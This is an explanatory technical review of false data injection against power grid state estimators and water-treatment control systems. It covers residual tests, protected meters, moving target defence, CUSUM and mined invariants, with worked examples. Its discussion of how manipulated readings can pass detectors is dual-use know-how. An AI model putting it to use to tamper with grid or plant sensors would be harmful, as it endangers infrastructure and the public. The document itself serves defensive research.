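Results that depend on the cap therefore also depend on how the control room checks its loads. If it compares them with good forecasts, an undetected shift of 20% is unrealistic and the studies overstate the danger. If it doesn't check them, larger shifts may pass too. The finding that even a 90% shift caused no overloads when there was no outage is more useful because it holds whether or not a cap is enforced.

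### False undervoltage

In the studies so far, the attacker wants to keep the readings inside the limits. Zhang, Liu and Wu examined an attack with the opposite aim, in which false data make healthy voltages appear to fall below the limit so that the operator sees a problem that does not exist.

One study simulated a distribution feeder with 69 nodes and an allowed voltage band of 0.95 to 1.05 per unit. The attacker knew the electrical properties of the lines in one region and could change the power readings there. The false data had to leave conditions at the edge of the region unchanged, keep the total net load (consumption minus local generation, such as rooftop solar) the same, and hold each node's change within a cap. The study imposed the cap because an operator who sees an undervoltage may well inspect the readings behind it.

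The result depended on where the region was. On the main feeder, the largest false drop was 0.017 per unit and no node appeared to leave the band. On a side branch, where higher line impedance means the same change in power causes a larger change in voltage, the largest false drop was 0.057 per unit and six nodes appeared to be below 0.95. These figures are for the hour of highest demand. At intermediate demand, five nodes appeared to be below the limit, and at the lowest demand, only one did. The effect was worse when the operator had fewer meters on the branch, as is common in distribution networks.

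Here the range limit works as designed, and the harm comes from the alarm it raises. Discarding every voltage below 0.95 would not help, because genuine undervoltages would be discarded too. Zhang, Liu and Wu ended the simulation before any operator response. If an operator raised the voltage by 0.057 to correct a false drop of that size, a node actually at 1.00 would rise to 1.057, above the upper limit.

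Researchers still use net load redistribution to test defences. One such defence, moving target defence, deliberately changes the electrical properties of some lines so that false readings prepared for the old properties no longer fit. *Quantum-Assisted D-FACTS Scheduling for Moving Target Defense under Switching Limits* (2026) uses a 118-bus system and allows only changes that keep all voltages between 0.94 and 1.06 per unit, so the voltage band constrains the defender. The simulated attacker does not adjust the false data after the change, which makes the defender's task easier.

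### Load patterns in place of fixed caps

Operators have years of records of how loads behave, and Pinceti and colleagues use such records in place of a fixed cap. Their detector is a nearest-neighbour method. It stores past sets of loads and measures how far the current set is from the most similar one:

d = minᵣ ‖p − hᵣ‖

p is the list of current loads, hᵣ is the list from past hour *r*, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. The detector raises an alarm if d exceeds a threshold. It needs only attack-free records.

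Measuring how far a new pair of readings is from its nearest neighbour in the stored data can reveal an unusual combination that range limits would accept. Suppose two loads have always risen and fallen together, and the stored pairs are 80 and 40, 100 and 50, and 120 and 60 megawatts. A new pair of 101 and 51 is 1.4 megawatts from its nearest neighbour. A new pair of 80 and 60 is 20 megawatts from its nearest neighbour, but range limits would accept it because each value is within its load's historical range.

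The method worked well on a 30-bus system but at first failed on the 2,000-bus Texas grid. For around 280 manipulations with a load shift of 15%, the distances looked just like those of normal hours. Each manipulation changed only 100 to 200 of the grid's 1,125 loads, so the normal variation of the others hid the change. To fix this, the researchers formed 35 groups of neighbouring loads, starting from the largest loads, and ran the detector on each group separately. An alarm in any group counts as an alarm for the whole grid.

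They then tested the grouped version on 8,861 manipulations designed to overload a line without triggering the residual test, with shifts from 1% to 15%. For shifts between 10% and 15%, the detector caught 80% to 100% of the manipulations, with false alarms in 0.5% to 3% of normal hours. (The journal version misprints the detection figures as 0.8% and 1.0%, but the preprint has them right.) The detector did poorly on very small shifts, but it caught nearly all the manipulations that would have caused a serious overload. Random changes scattered across the grid were harder to detect than designed ones because each group contained fewer altered loads, but they were also less likely to overload anything.

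These 8,861 cases are consistent with the finding that false data could not overload the same kind of grid without an outage, because the two studies dispatched the grid differently. The 2020 study included N-1 margins, which kept every branch below 90% of its limit in normal operation. Pinceti and colleagues left those margins out of their dispatch model and looked for hours in which some branch already carried at least 90% of its limit. The detector was therefore tested on a grid more vulnerable than a well-run transmission system should be.

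A detector that runs hourly with a false alarm rate of 0.5% to 3% raises between 44 and 264 false alarms a year. If the same rate held for a detector that ran every minute, as an estimator like PJM's does, it would raise 7 to 43 a day. Operators can adjust the threshold to get fewer alarms, but the detector will then miss more attacks. The alarms also help show where the false data is. In groups that raised an alarm, 82% of the loads were false on average, compared with 10% in the others.

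The test probably overstates the detector's performance for two reasons. First, the researchers divided the hours of a single year at random into stored records and test hours, so the records for a 3 p.m. test hour often included 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. on the same day. In service, the detector would have no later hours to compare with, and new factories, new solar panels and unusual weather would produce genuine patterns absent from its records. Second, the manipulations were designed only to pass the residual test, not to resemble past load patterns. The detection rates therefore apply to an attacker who does not know about the detector or ignores it.

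After an alarm, the operator still has to choose which loads to use for dispatch. Chu, Kosut and Sankar substituted their predicted loads whenever their own detector, a trained classifier, raised an alarm. This greatly reduced the worst overloads for shifts of 4% and more. But at a shift of 1%, the substitution caused a larger overload than the false data would have, because the prediction error was larger than the manipulation.

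## Checking readings against each other: the residual test

The residual test compares all the readings from a grid at once, so it can catch contradictions that range limits miss.

### Fit, sum, compare

Even the best-fitting state, x̂, leaves small differences between the actual and the implied readings, called residuals, because every meter has some error. The test uses the sum that weighted least squares minimises, with x̂ put in for the state:

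J = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x̂))² / σᵢ²

J is therefore already available when the estimator finishes. A small J means that some state of the grid fits the readings well.

The operator then needs a threshold for J. If meter errors are independent and normally distributed, J follows a chi-squared distribution. The shape of this distribution depends only on its degrees of freedom, which equal the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, and its average equals that same number. The operator chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and sets the threshold at the value that J would exceed at that rate if all the readings were genuine (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2016, in the survey *False Data Injection on State Estimation in Power Systems*).

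For example, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, simulated a 14-bus grid with 68 readings and 27 unknowns, which leaves 41 degrees of freedom. Genuine readings gave a J of around 41, and the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate was 56.9.

### A junction with three meters

The smallest useful example is the junction with one incoming and two outgoing lines, where the reading on meter 1 should equal the sum of the readings on meters 2 and 3. Three readings estimate two unknowns, which leaves one degree of freedom. Suppose each meter has a typical error of 1 ampere and the readings are 100, 60 and 40 amperes.

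If someone raises meter 2 alone to 70, the readings are out of balance by 10 amperes. The best fit adjusts each reading by 3.33 amperes, because all three meters are equally precise, and gives balanced currents of 103.3, 66.7 and 36.7. J is then 3 × 3.33², or 33.3. This exceeds the threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom and a 5% false-alarm rate, so the alarm goes off.

For this junction, J is always the square of the imbalance, divided by three. An imbalance therefore has to reach about 3.4 amperes to trigger the alarm.

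| Readings of meters 1, 2, 3 (A) | Imbalance (A) | J | Result at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 60, 40 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 100, 63, 40 | 3 | 3.0 | Pass |
| 100, 70, 40 | 10 | 33.3 | Alarm |
| 110, 70, 40 | 0 | 0 | Pass |

The table leaves out noise. Real readings at this junction are typically out of balance by 1.7 amperes even without tampering, so a false 3.4 amperes on meter 2 would trigger the alarm about half the time. A false 10 amperes would trigger it nearly every time.

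Three meters are too few to show which one is wrong, but larger grids have more cross-checks. Liu, Ning and Reiter describe the classical procedure, in which the software removes the reading with the largest normalised residual, runs the estimate again and repeats this until the test passes. This works for isolated faults, but when several errors are related, the largest residual can belong to a good meter. Engineers developed more elaborate methods for such cases in the 1980s.

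### Setting the false-alarm rate

Researchers often use a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would be impractical in a control room because an estimator that runs once a minute would raise 72 false alarms a day. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces that to one or two a day, but imbalances of up to 5.7 amperes, rather than 3.4, would then pass the test at the three-meter junction.

One bad reading is harder to detect in a larger grid, because J is a sum over all readings and its random variation grows with the number of terms. On the 14-bus grid of Liu, Wu and Liu, a single reading would have to be wrong by at least four times its typical error for the test to catch it half the time. On their 118-bus grid, where the threshold was 401, it would have to be wrong by nearly seven times its typical error. This is one reason to check the largest individual residual as well as the sum.

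The threshold also depends on the assumed meter errors. If the operator assumes meters are twice as noisy as they really are, every term in J shrinks by a factor of four and the test becomes far too lenient. If neighbouring meters have correlated errors, for example because they share a transformer or converter, J no longer follows a chi-squared distribution.

### Why consistent readings pass

The last row of the table matters most for manipulation. Raising meters 1 and 2 together by 10 amperes leaves J at zero, and so would raising them by 900, because the test compares the readings only with one another and they still agree.

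The three readings are the coordinates of a point in space. The points whose first coordinate equals the sum of the other two form a plane, which contains every set of readings that the junction could physically produce. Noise moves a genuine point slightly off the plane. J is the squared distance from the point to the plane, measured in typical errors. The readings 100, 70 and 40 are 5.77 amperes from the plane, and 5.77 squared is 33.3. The test accepts every point within 1.96 amperes of the plane, so the accepted region is a slab just under 4 amperes thick that extends without limit in every direction along the plane.

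A manipulation that moves the point along the plane doesn't change the point's distance from the plane, so J stays the same. The noise in the genuine readings also carries over unchanged. The estimator treats the whole manipulation as a change in the grid and reports the wrong currents with its usual confidence.

A grid works the same way in more dimensions. With *m* readings and *n* unknowns, the physically possible readings form an *n*-dimensional surface in *m*-dimensional space, which is flat in the DC model and curved in the full AC model. In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter proved for the DC model that a false change in the readings leaves the residuals unchanged if it equals the change that some other state would have caused. Power engineers already knew that some errors don't change the residuals, and Dán and Sandberg cite work on this from the 1980s in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes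 for State Estimators in Power Systems* (2010). Liu, Ning and Reiter added the idea that someone might produce such errors deliberately.

The residual test therefore limits how far false readings can depart from physical consistency, but not how far they can be from the true values. Only other checks, such as range limits and comparisons with forecasts, limit that error.

The test still makes manipulation considerably harder, because it forces the attacker to alter several meters at once instead of just one. In the simulations of Liu, Ning and Reiter on a 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker had to alter 10 meters in most cases to give one chosen state variable a specific false value. Dán and Sandberg found that on their 14-bus and 118-bus grids, an attacker who wanted to falsify one reading usually had to change six others. These numbers are small compared with the size of the grid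 because each reading depends only on conditions at its own bus and neighbouring ones.

### From the linear model to the AC model

In the DC model, the same changes pass whatever the grid's state, because its surface is flat. An attacker needs to know the grid's layout and line properties but not its present state. The AC surface is curved, so a change that stays on it at 3 a.m. may leave it at the evening peak. The attacker also needs to know the present voltages and angles, at least in the affected area. Deng and colleagues cite experiments in which manipulations based on the linear model needed information about operating conditions to succeed against an AC estimator.

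Hug and Giampapa (2012), in *Vulnerability Assessment of AC State Estimation*, extended the analysis to the AC model and showed that false data can stay hidden there too. They also found advantages for the defender. One is that some buses have no generation or consumption, so the operator knows without a meter that their power injection is zero. An attacker cannot falsify this value, so any false flows around such a bus must add up to zero. Their method calculates how many readings, and which ones, an attacker would have to alter to stay hidden. An operator can use this to decide which meters to protect first.

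### False readings learned from past data

Both analyses assume an attacker who knows the grid's layout and line properties, which outsiders normally don't. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (February 2026), Xiao and Weng asked whether an attacker needs that knowledge. Their attacker has a long record of the grid's past readings and knows the general form of the AC equations, but not the properties of the lines.

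They first state a detectability limit. False readings that stay close enough to the surface of physically possible readings cannot be told from genuine ones by the size of the residual, however the attacker arrived at them. A theorem then gives conditions under which a model trained on past readings would produce such readings. It has three assumptions:

- The AC equations can be written as fixed coefficients multiplied by known functions of the voltages and angles.
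- Genuine readings pass the residual test at least as often as its setting promises, for instance 95% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate.
- The trained model reproduces every genuine reading exactly, including its noise.

According to the theorem, if all three assumptions hold, the false readings pass at least as often as the threshold is set to pass genuine ones, whatever the size of the change. The first assumption is true of standard grid equations, and the second is how operators set the threshold. The third is unrealistic, as the paper acknowledges, because training data are finite and models imperfect. The proof also has a weak step. It concludes that the false readings must pass equally often because they belong to the set of possible genuine readings, but that set includes noisy readings that fail. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

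Xiao and Weng simulated six standard test systems with 14, 30, 39, 57, 118 and 200 buses. For each, they generated 1,440 sets of readings from the full AC equations, using demand records from a Pittsburgh utility and adding 2% noise. They altered the readings and ran the residual test at a 5% false-alarm rate. They also tried a learned detector that flags readings that a trained network reproduces poorly.

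| Size of the false change, relative to the standard one | Passed the residual test | Passed the learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 94.6% |

Genuine readings pass about 95% of the time at this setting, so the residual test barely distinguished them from manipulated ones. The pass rate fell as the changes grew because the trained model was an imperfect copy of the physics, and larger changes carried the readings further from the surface. But a thirtyfold increase in size only raised the alarm rate from 3.0% to 7.6%. At one run a minute, 7.6% is about 109 alarms a day, compared with 72 for genuine data. Someone who counted alarms over a day might notice the difference, but it is almost undetectable from a single run.

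On all six systems, the standard change passed at least as often as the setting implies, for false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. Two earlier methods of learning false data from records did worse, particularly at the higher false-alarm rates.

The attacker's success depended on how many past readings it had and how many meters it controlled. When the researchers cut the record of past readings from 1,440 sets to 144, the pass rate fell on every system. On the 14-bus system, the pass rate declined slowly as the attacker controlled fewer meters, then dropped sharply below a certain number. That number is doubtful, because the paper describes a set of 14 readings but varies how many the attacker controls from 1 to 20. It is still plausible that controlling fewer meters lowers the pass rate, because the test can check the false readings against the genuine ones that remain.

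Two features of the set-up favoured the attacker. The paper describes changes in load and generation but none in the layout of the grid, whereas real operators routinely take lines out of service for maintenance, and a record that mixes several layouts would be harder to learn from. The simulation also had no range check on voltages. The standard change shifted the estimated states by about its nominal size of 0.1. If that means 0.1 per unit of voltage, a bus at 1.00 would appear to be at 1.10, outside the usual operating range, and would raise an alarm. A shift a tenth as large would stay well inside the range. Nobody has tested how much a range check would add here, but it would presumably stop the larger changes and miss the smaller ones, which were also the most likely to pass the residual test.

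### Readings that fit too well

The residual test only raises an alarm when J is too large, because broken meters make it larger. Liu, Wu and Liu (November 2026) noticed that some false data make J too small. A network trained to generate readings tends to learn the regular part of its training data and leave out the random part, so its output can be less noisy than any real set of meters would produce. On the 14-bus grid, J was around 41 for genuine readings and around 8 for generated ones, and the ordinary test caught none of the generated readings.

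With the false data, the estimated flow on the most affected line was wrong by 4.9 megawatts in the median case, about 16% of the flow, compared with 0.3 megawatts in normal operation. Most engineers would consider a J of 8 an excellent fit.

Their simplest remedy keeps the same statistic and adds a lower threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate and 41 degrees of freedom, the software would accept values of J between about 25 and 61 and flag everything else. This rule needs no examples of attacks, and it reached an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.003 for the ordinary test. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The rule also worked unchanged after the researchers added or removed lines, because the chi-squared curve depends on the number of spare readings, not the layout. A small neural network trained to classify J did slightly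 better, with a mean F1 above 0.98 on grids of 14, 39, 57 and 118 buses.

These scores come from test sets with equal numbers of genuine and false readings, so they understate the burden of false alarms in service. The score fell to about 0.64 when the researchers gave neighbouring meters correlated noise.

A more basic limitation is that the lower threshold helps only against false data that have lost their noise. The manipulation that Liu, Ning and Reiter analysed keeps the genuine noise and leaves J at its ordinary value. The false readings in the February study by Xiao and Weng also had residuals like those of normal data, so the lower threshold would probably catch few of them. The paper leaves attackers who take noise into account to future work.

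### Protecting a basic set of meters

If an attacker cannot change some of the readings, the false ones must be consistent with them. At the three-meter junction, if the operator secures only meter 3, the false readings 110, 70 and 40 still pass, because the attacker can change readings 1 and 2 by the same amount. If the operator secures meters 1 and 3, the attacker cannot change reading 2 by more than a few amperes without breaking the balance. Two secure meters are enough because the junction has only two unknowns.

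In *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) proved that protecting a basic set of measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect false data injection in the DC model. A basic set is a smallest set that determines the whole state by itself, so it has as many readings as there are unknowns. Protecting that many readings is not enough if they leave part of the grid undetermined, because that part remains open to manipulation.

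Dán and Sandberg calculated how much of the metering an operator would have to protect on two test grids. On the 14-bus grid, it was 13 of 54 meters, or 4 of 14 substations if one secure device covers all the readings that leave a substation. On the 118-bus grid, the best of their methods needed 34 of 118 substations. Their test grids had more meters for their size than real grids usually do, so in practice the protected share of meters would be higher. Even a quarter of the roughly 51,000 values that PJM's estimator uses would be nearly 13,000. The calculation also covers only phase angles, while an AC estimator has to find voltage magnitudes too, which would roughly double the number of unknowns.

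Partial protection helps little. Securing one more meter generally made no significant difference to the number of meters an attacker would need. On the 118-bus grid, an attacker still needed to reach only a few substations even when protection was nearly complete. The benefit comes mostly at the end, which is a problem for a utility that has to spread the investment over many years. Spreading it out need not waste money, though. On the 14-bus grid, a utility that added protected meters one at a time in the recommended order ended up with the same 13 it would have needed anyway.

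The security of a protected meter is also an assumption. Deng and colleagues list measures such as guards, video monitoring, authentication and encryption, but object that most studies treat a protected meter as impossible to compromise. Encryption stops someone from changing a reading on its way to the control centre, but not from tampering with the meter itself. A minimal set of protected meters also has no reserve, so if one fails or a line outage cuts the grid in a new place, part of the state is open to manipulation again until someone repairs the meter or secures another one.

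### Independent phasor measurements

Phasor measurement units can reduce the number of meters that need protection, because their angle readings can confirm part of the state without going through the estimator. Deng and colleagues report a rule from Bobba, Rogers and colleagues that each state variable the operator can verify independently leaves one fewer reading to protect. On a 14-bus grid with 13 unknown angles, five such units would leave eight meters to secure.

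Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018) write in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* that phasor measurement units are expensive, and that much existing grid equipment has a service life of decades and cannot easily be replaced. The phasor data also have to reach the control centre by a route that the attacker doesn't control, or the attacker can falsify them too.

Phasor units are vulnerable through their shared clock, because someone can imitate the GPS signal that sets it. On a 60-hertz grid, a clock error of a tenth of a millisecond shifts the measured angle by 2.2 degrees. On a line with a reactance of 0.1 per unit on a 100-megawatt base, that shift looks like a change in flow of nearly 38 megawatts. Deng and colleagues cite several published countermeasures against false GPS signals, but a unit without them does not provide fully independent evidence.

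### Moving target defence

Protected meters and phasor units restrict what the attacker can change. Moving target defence instead makes the attacker's knowledge of the grid out of date. The operator changes line reactances without revealing the new values, using devices called D-FACTS that some transmission lines carry to steer power flows.

For example, two parallel lines between the same two buses might each have a reactance of 0.1 per unit and carry 60 megawatts. Because the reactances are equal, the flows must be equal, so adding the same false amount to both readings goes undetected. If the operator raises the reactance of one line by 20% and the angle difference stays the same, that line carries 50 megawatts while the other still carries 60, and the two flows must always keep a ratio of 5 to 6. Adding 30 megawatts to both readings then gives 80 and 90, but a flow of 80 on the first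 line requires 96 on the second. If each meter has a typical error of 1 megawatt, J is about 14.8 and the alarm goes off.

Smaller false increases still pass. With a 20% change in reactance and a 5% false-alarm rate, those below about 15 megawatts stay under the threshold. A 50% change lowers this limit to about 7 megawatts. According to *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021), studies typically assume that the devices can change a line's reactance by at most 20% to 50%.

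Geometrically, the operator tilts the surface of possible readings. A false change that ran along the old surface usually points away from the new one, but the two surfaces can still share directions, just as two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space always share at least a line. Lakshminarayana and Yau showed this on a 4-bus grid. They tried a 20% change on each of the four lines in turn and tested each change against two attacks based on the old values. Every change exposed one attack and missed the other, which left a residual of zero.

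Their condition for catching every such attack is that the old and new surfaces be at right angles, in a sense that extends to any number of dimensions. Most grids can't meet it. In the DC model, all the readings follow from the flows on the lines, so the two surfaces have to overlap unless the grid has at least twice as many lines as unknown angles. The 14-bus test grid has 20 lines and 13 unknown angles, and the 118-bus grid has 186 lines and 117 unknown angles, so on both some false data will go undetected whatever the operator does to the reactances. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) also concludes that most practical grids have too few lines, meters or devices for complete protection.

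The defence also raises generation costs in normal operation, because the operator would otherwise set the reactances to minimise them. In the 4-bus example, generation cost $11,500 before the change and between 0.1% and 1.1% more afterwards. (The paper's table gives $15,950 for one of the four cases, but the generator outputs beside it imply $11,595.) Larger changes expose more false data and generally cost more. Lakshminarayana and Yau compare the expense to an insurance premium, which the operator pays whether or not anyone attacks.

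*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) treats this running cost as the only one that matters, because the devices are already installed for other purposes. That is fair for a grid with enough of them, but the survey's point about missing devices suggests many utilities would have to buy more.

The changes have to be frequent enough that the attacker can't learn the new values. Lakshminarayana and Yau suggest making one every hour. They cite research in which an attacker needed 500 to 1,000 sets of readings to get false data past the test on a 14-bus grid, and they assume that useful readings arrive 5 to 10 seconds apart. Collecting enough readings would then take between 42 minutes and nearly three hours, so an hourly change is slightly too slow in the attacker's best case. They think the assumed spacing favors the attacker, though,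 because successive readings on a real grid are much alike and add little information.

The changes should be varied as well as frequent. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, point out that most methods compute a single best change for each operating condition. Similar conditions therefore produce similar changes, and an attacker can learn the pattern over time. The devices needed for the change may also be busy controlling power flows. Xiao and Weng instead use a generative model that proposes several changes for the same condition, and the operator can choose among them. In tests on 118-bus and 300-bus systems, the model produced plans about ten times faster than methods that solve the optimisation problem afresh, with a better balance between detection and generation cost.

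## Checking readings over time: process models and invariants

The residual test checks each set of readings without using earlier ones. It also needs spare sensors, which many industrial plants lack. But physical processes change in predictable ways, so software can compare each reading with a value calculated from earlier readings and the latest commands to pumps and valves.

### Predicting the next reading

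A process model is a formula that predicts a sensor's next reading. In the basic scheme that Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues (2018) describe in *A Survey of Physics-Based Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, software builds such models for a plant and treats a departure from them as a possible false reading or false command. For a water tank, the model follows from the conservation of mass:

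hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (Qᵢₙ − Qₒᵤₜ) t / A

Here h is the level, Q the flow in or out, t the time between readings and A the area of the tank's base. Suppose the base is 10 square metres, the open inlet valve lets in 50 litres a second and the outlet pump removes 30. The level should then rise by 20 millimetres in ten seconds. If the sensor shows a rise of 45 millimetres, the reading is 25 millimetres above the prediction. A simple rate limit would accept it, because the level could have risen by 50 millimetres with the pump off.

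Engineers can also fit a model to recorded data. An autoregressive model predicts a sensor's next value from that sensor's past values. A state-space model also uses the commands to the actuators, so its prediction can reflect a pump stopping right away, whereas an autoregressive model's prediction reflects it only after the level readings change.

### Judging one gap or adding them up

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a single gap exceeds a limit. Because it forgets each gap at once, it never notices a small error that always points to the same fault. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S that starts at zero. At each step

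S becomes max(0, S + |gap| − d)

and the alarm goes off when S passes a threshold. The allowance d lets ordinary errors drain away. With d = 0.5 and a threshold of 5, a steady gap of 1.0 adds 0.5 per step. S reaches exactly 5 at the tenth step and passes it at the eleventh. A steady gap below 0.5 never raises an alarm, because S stays at zero.

| Steady gap | CUSUM (d = 0.5, threshold 5) | Test on each gap alone (limit 3) |
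|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Never | Never |
| 0.6 | Step 51 | Never |
| 1.0 | Step 11 | Never |
| 2.0 | Step 4 | Never |
| 4.0 | Step 2 | Step 1 |

The single-gap test detects a large jump slightly faster, and a plant can run both. Engineers can't set the allowance d to zero, because noise and imperfections in the model produce gaps even when nothing is wrong, and S would climb until it raised a false alarm. d has to exceed the average gap in normal operation, so a better model permits a smaller d.

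The same arithmetic limits how fast false readings can drift undetected. If the software predicts each reading from the previous reported one, as in the tank formula, the gaps over n steps can add up to at most 5 + 0.5n without an alarm. With gaps in millimetres and one check a second, that is about 1.8 metres in an hour, compared with 10.8 metres under the single-gap test. CUSUM does not limit the drift's eventual size, so someone still has to compare the sensor with an independent gauge before the drift becomes dangerous.

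*Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) simulates a chemical reactor whose reported liquid level drifted slowly and steadily below the real one. The controller kept adding liquid to compensate, and the reactor overflowed 34 hours after the manipulation began. A chi-squared test on the gaps between predicted and received levels raised no alarm before the level crossed its safety limit.

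Azzam and colleagues' software calculates whether an attacker who stayed below the alarm threshold could push the plant from its present state into an unsafe one, and how close the plant might already be. It warns operators when the risk looks high. The software does not try to detect the drift itself, so a warning, which they compare to a failed login attempt, does not mean that an attack is under way. It can still prompt staff to check a gauge or save the controllers' data. Measuring how far the reported level was from the danger zone would not have helped here, because the reported level was false.

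Predicting a sensor's readings from its own recent values is a particularly weak check against gradual changes. Chu (2020), in the doctoral thesis *Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks on Power Systems*, tested predictive filters on phasor measurements and found that they caught sudden false changes but missed gradual ramps, probably because a filter that extrapolates from the last few samples also extrapolates the ramp. At 30 samples a second, a false shift of 3 degrees spread over a minute moves the angle by less than 0.002 degrees per sample. CUSUM would presumably help little, because once the filter follows the ramp, there is hardly any prediction error to accumulate.

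### Measuring what a detector lets through

Most evaluations count how many test attacks a detector catches. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) found that measure limited in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. They tested detectors on Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a room-sized working plant in Singapore that purifies water in six stages. One stage doses acid when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. Both kinds of test caught a falsified pH reading, but only CUSUM caught a compromised pump that kept running while it reported that it was off. CUSUM also caught every random manipulation they tried, which gave it a perfect detection rate.

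They then assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the alarm threshold, and always stays just below that threshold. Every detector has a detection rate of zero against this attacker, so they instead measured the largest deviation that undetected manipulation can cause per unit of time and the expected time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

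They prefer the time between false alarms to a false-alarm rate because a rate of 0.1% means little unless you know how many decisions the software makes. Operators can easily judge whether they could tolerate one false alarm an hour.

The detector that had looked perfect was not good enough against the stronger attacker. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes and pipes. The attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH that low undetected when the detector used the best of the three models compared, a complex nonlinear one, and less than three minutes when it used a linear model. None of the models prevented this indefinitely.

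The results for a water tank were better. Its controller closes the inlet at a reported level of 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1, so an attacker has to conceal a 0.3-metre rise to cause a spill. Twenty undetected manipulations lasted 40 minutes on average. The single-gap test prevented a spill only at settings that produced many false alarms. CUSUM prevented it with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable, but it amounts to eight or nine false alarms a day for one tank. The estimate is based on only about three alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

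Urbina and colleagues also recorded network traffic at an American water utility with more than 100 controllers, because a testbed cannot show how often a detector would raise false alarms in a large, busy plant. They could not attack the utility, but they calculated how far a false signal could deviate at each alarm setting. CUSUM again allowed smaller deviations than the single-gap test. Adding a second, closely correlated signal to the model reduced the possible deviation further, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two.

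In a simulation of grid frequency control, the attacker compromised actuators instead of sensors. State-space models limited the frequency deviation to about a tenth of what autoregressive models allowed. A controller that responded only to the present error left the frequency away from 60 hertz for as long as the attack lasted. One that also responded to the accumulated error brought it back, although the temporary deviation could be large. Responding to accumulated error did not help against false sensor readings, because the controller then corrects the process based on a false value.

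Falsifying a sensor is also easier to do undetected than misusing an actuator. An attacker knows exactly what a falsified sensor will report, but the effect of a changed command depends partly on things the attacker can't control, such as how much electricity consumers use in the next second.

All of these bounds assume that some of the data is genuine. Urbina and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can report exactly what the model predicts while the plant does something else. They also consider how to respond to an alarm an open problem. In their earlier work, the controller responded to an alarm by ignoring its sensors and relying on predictions, and they focused on ensuring that this switch would never be dangerous if the alarm was false.

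### Rules that hold in every normal state

An invariant is a condition that a plant meets in every normal state. For example, if the inlet valve is open and the outlet pump is off, the tank level must rise. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) gives another. If one tank is high, the next tank is low and the valve between them is open, the transfer pump must be on.

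The rule about the level is stronger than the rule about the pump because it follows from the conservation of mass, while the pump rule only describes how engineers programmed the controller. An operator who stops the pump by hand breaks the pump rule without any attack.

Engineers traditionally write invariants from design drawings. SWaT has 38 such rules, and WADI, a companion testbed that distributes water to consumer tanks, has 22. Writing them takes a long time, and a plant never matches its drawings exactly. Feng and colleagues derived rules from records of normal operation instead. Their software describes each second of the record as a list of true statements, such as "pump 1 is on" or "the level is rising at its usual filling rate". It then looks for statements that are true whenever certain others are. A stricter setting gave 5,805 rules for SWaT and a looser one 17,737.

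They compared the rules on two days of WADI data with 15 types of attack. They also tested a neural network that predicts the next readings.

| Detector on WADI | Normal seconds flagged | Attack seconds flagged | Attack types caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 hand-written rules | 0.60% | 46% | 11 of 15 |
| Neural prediction, strict setting | 0.03% | 12% | 2 of 15 |
| Neural prediction, looser setting | 0.12% | 43% | 7 of 15 |
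| 3,259 mined rules | 0.02% | 41% | 14 of 15 |
| 45,847 mined rules | 0.21% | 47% | 15 of 15 |

The mined rules did best, and the smaller set raised one-thirtieth as many false alarms as the hand-written rules. But the standard for "caught" is lenient, because a detector only has to flag an attack type's seconds more than five times as often as normal ones. For the 3,259 rules, flagging just over 0.1% of an attack was enough. The neural network was also at a disadvantage because its alarm judged each gap separately. Using CUSUM instead might have narrowed the mined rules' lead.

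Mined rules also depend on what happened during the recording. Umer, Mathur and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating Design and Data Centric Approaches to Generate Invariants for Distributed Attack Detection*, compared design-based and data-based rules at a working water treatment plant. They concluded that neither approach is adequate alone and that engineers should combine them.

### Language models as rule writers

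Language models offer a way to combine the two sources. They can propose relations from a plant's documents, and software can then check these against the plant's data. *INVARLLM* (Abshari, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used five language models to propose 80 different relations from the documentation of SWaT, and 38 passed a statistical test on normal data. For WADI, 12 of 74 passed. One of the SWaT relations that passed links the change in a tank's level to a flow meter on the inlet and the state of two outlet pumps. The software refits each relation in a moving window of 10 to 65 minutes and raises an alarm when the fit suddenly worsens.

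The method caught 29 of the 36 attacks on SWaT and 13 of the 15 on WADI, with no false alarms. These are counts of incidents, and an alarm is correct if it overlaps an attack at any point. The method raised only 22 alarms on SWaT, so some of them must have covered more than one attack.

The results are much weaker when counted by the second. The method flagged 22% of the attack seconds on SWaT and 4.1% of the normal ones, or about four and a half hours of alarm in four days while no attack was in progress. Most of this alarm time came directly after attacks, while the window still contained false readings. Abshari and colleagues argue that operators would see these alarms as part of the same incident, which is reasonable. They also found that the alarm stopped in the middle of an attack that lasted more than ten hours, because a window full of false readings can fit just as smoothly as one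 full of genuine readings.

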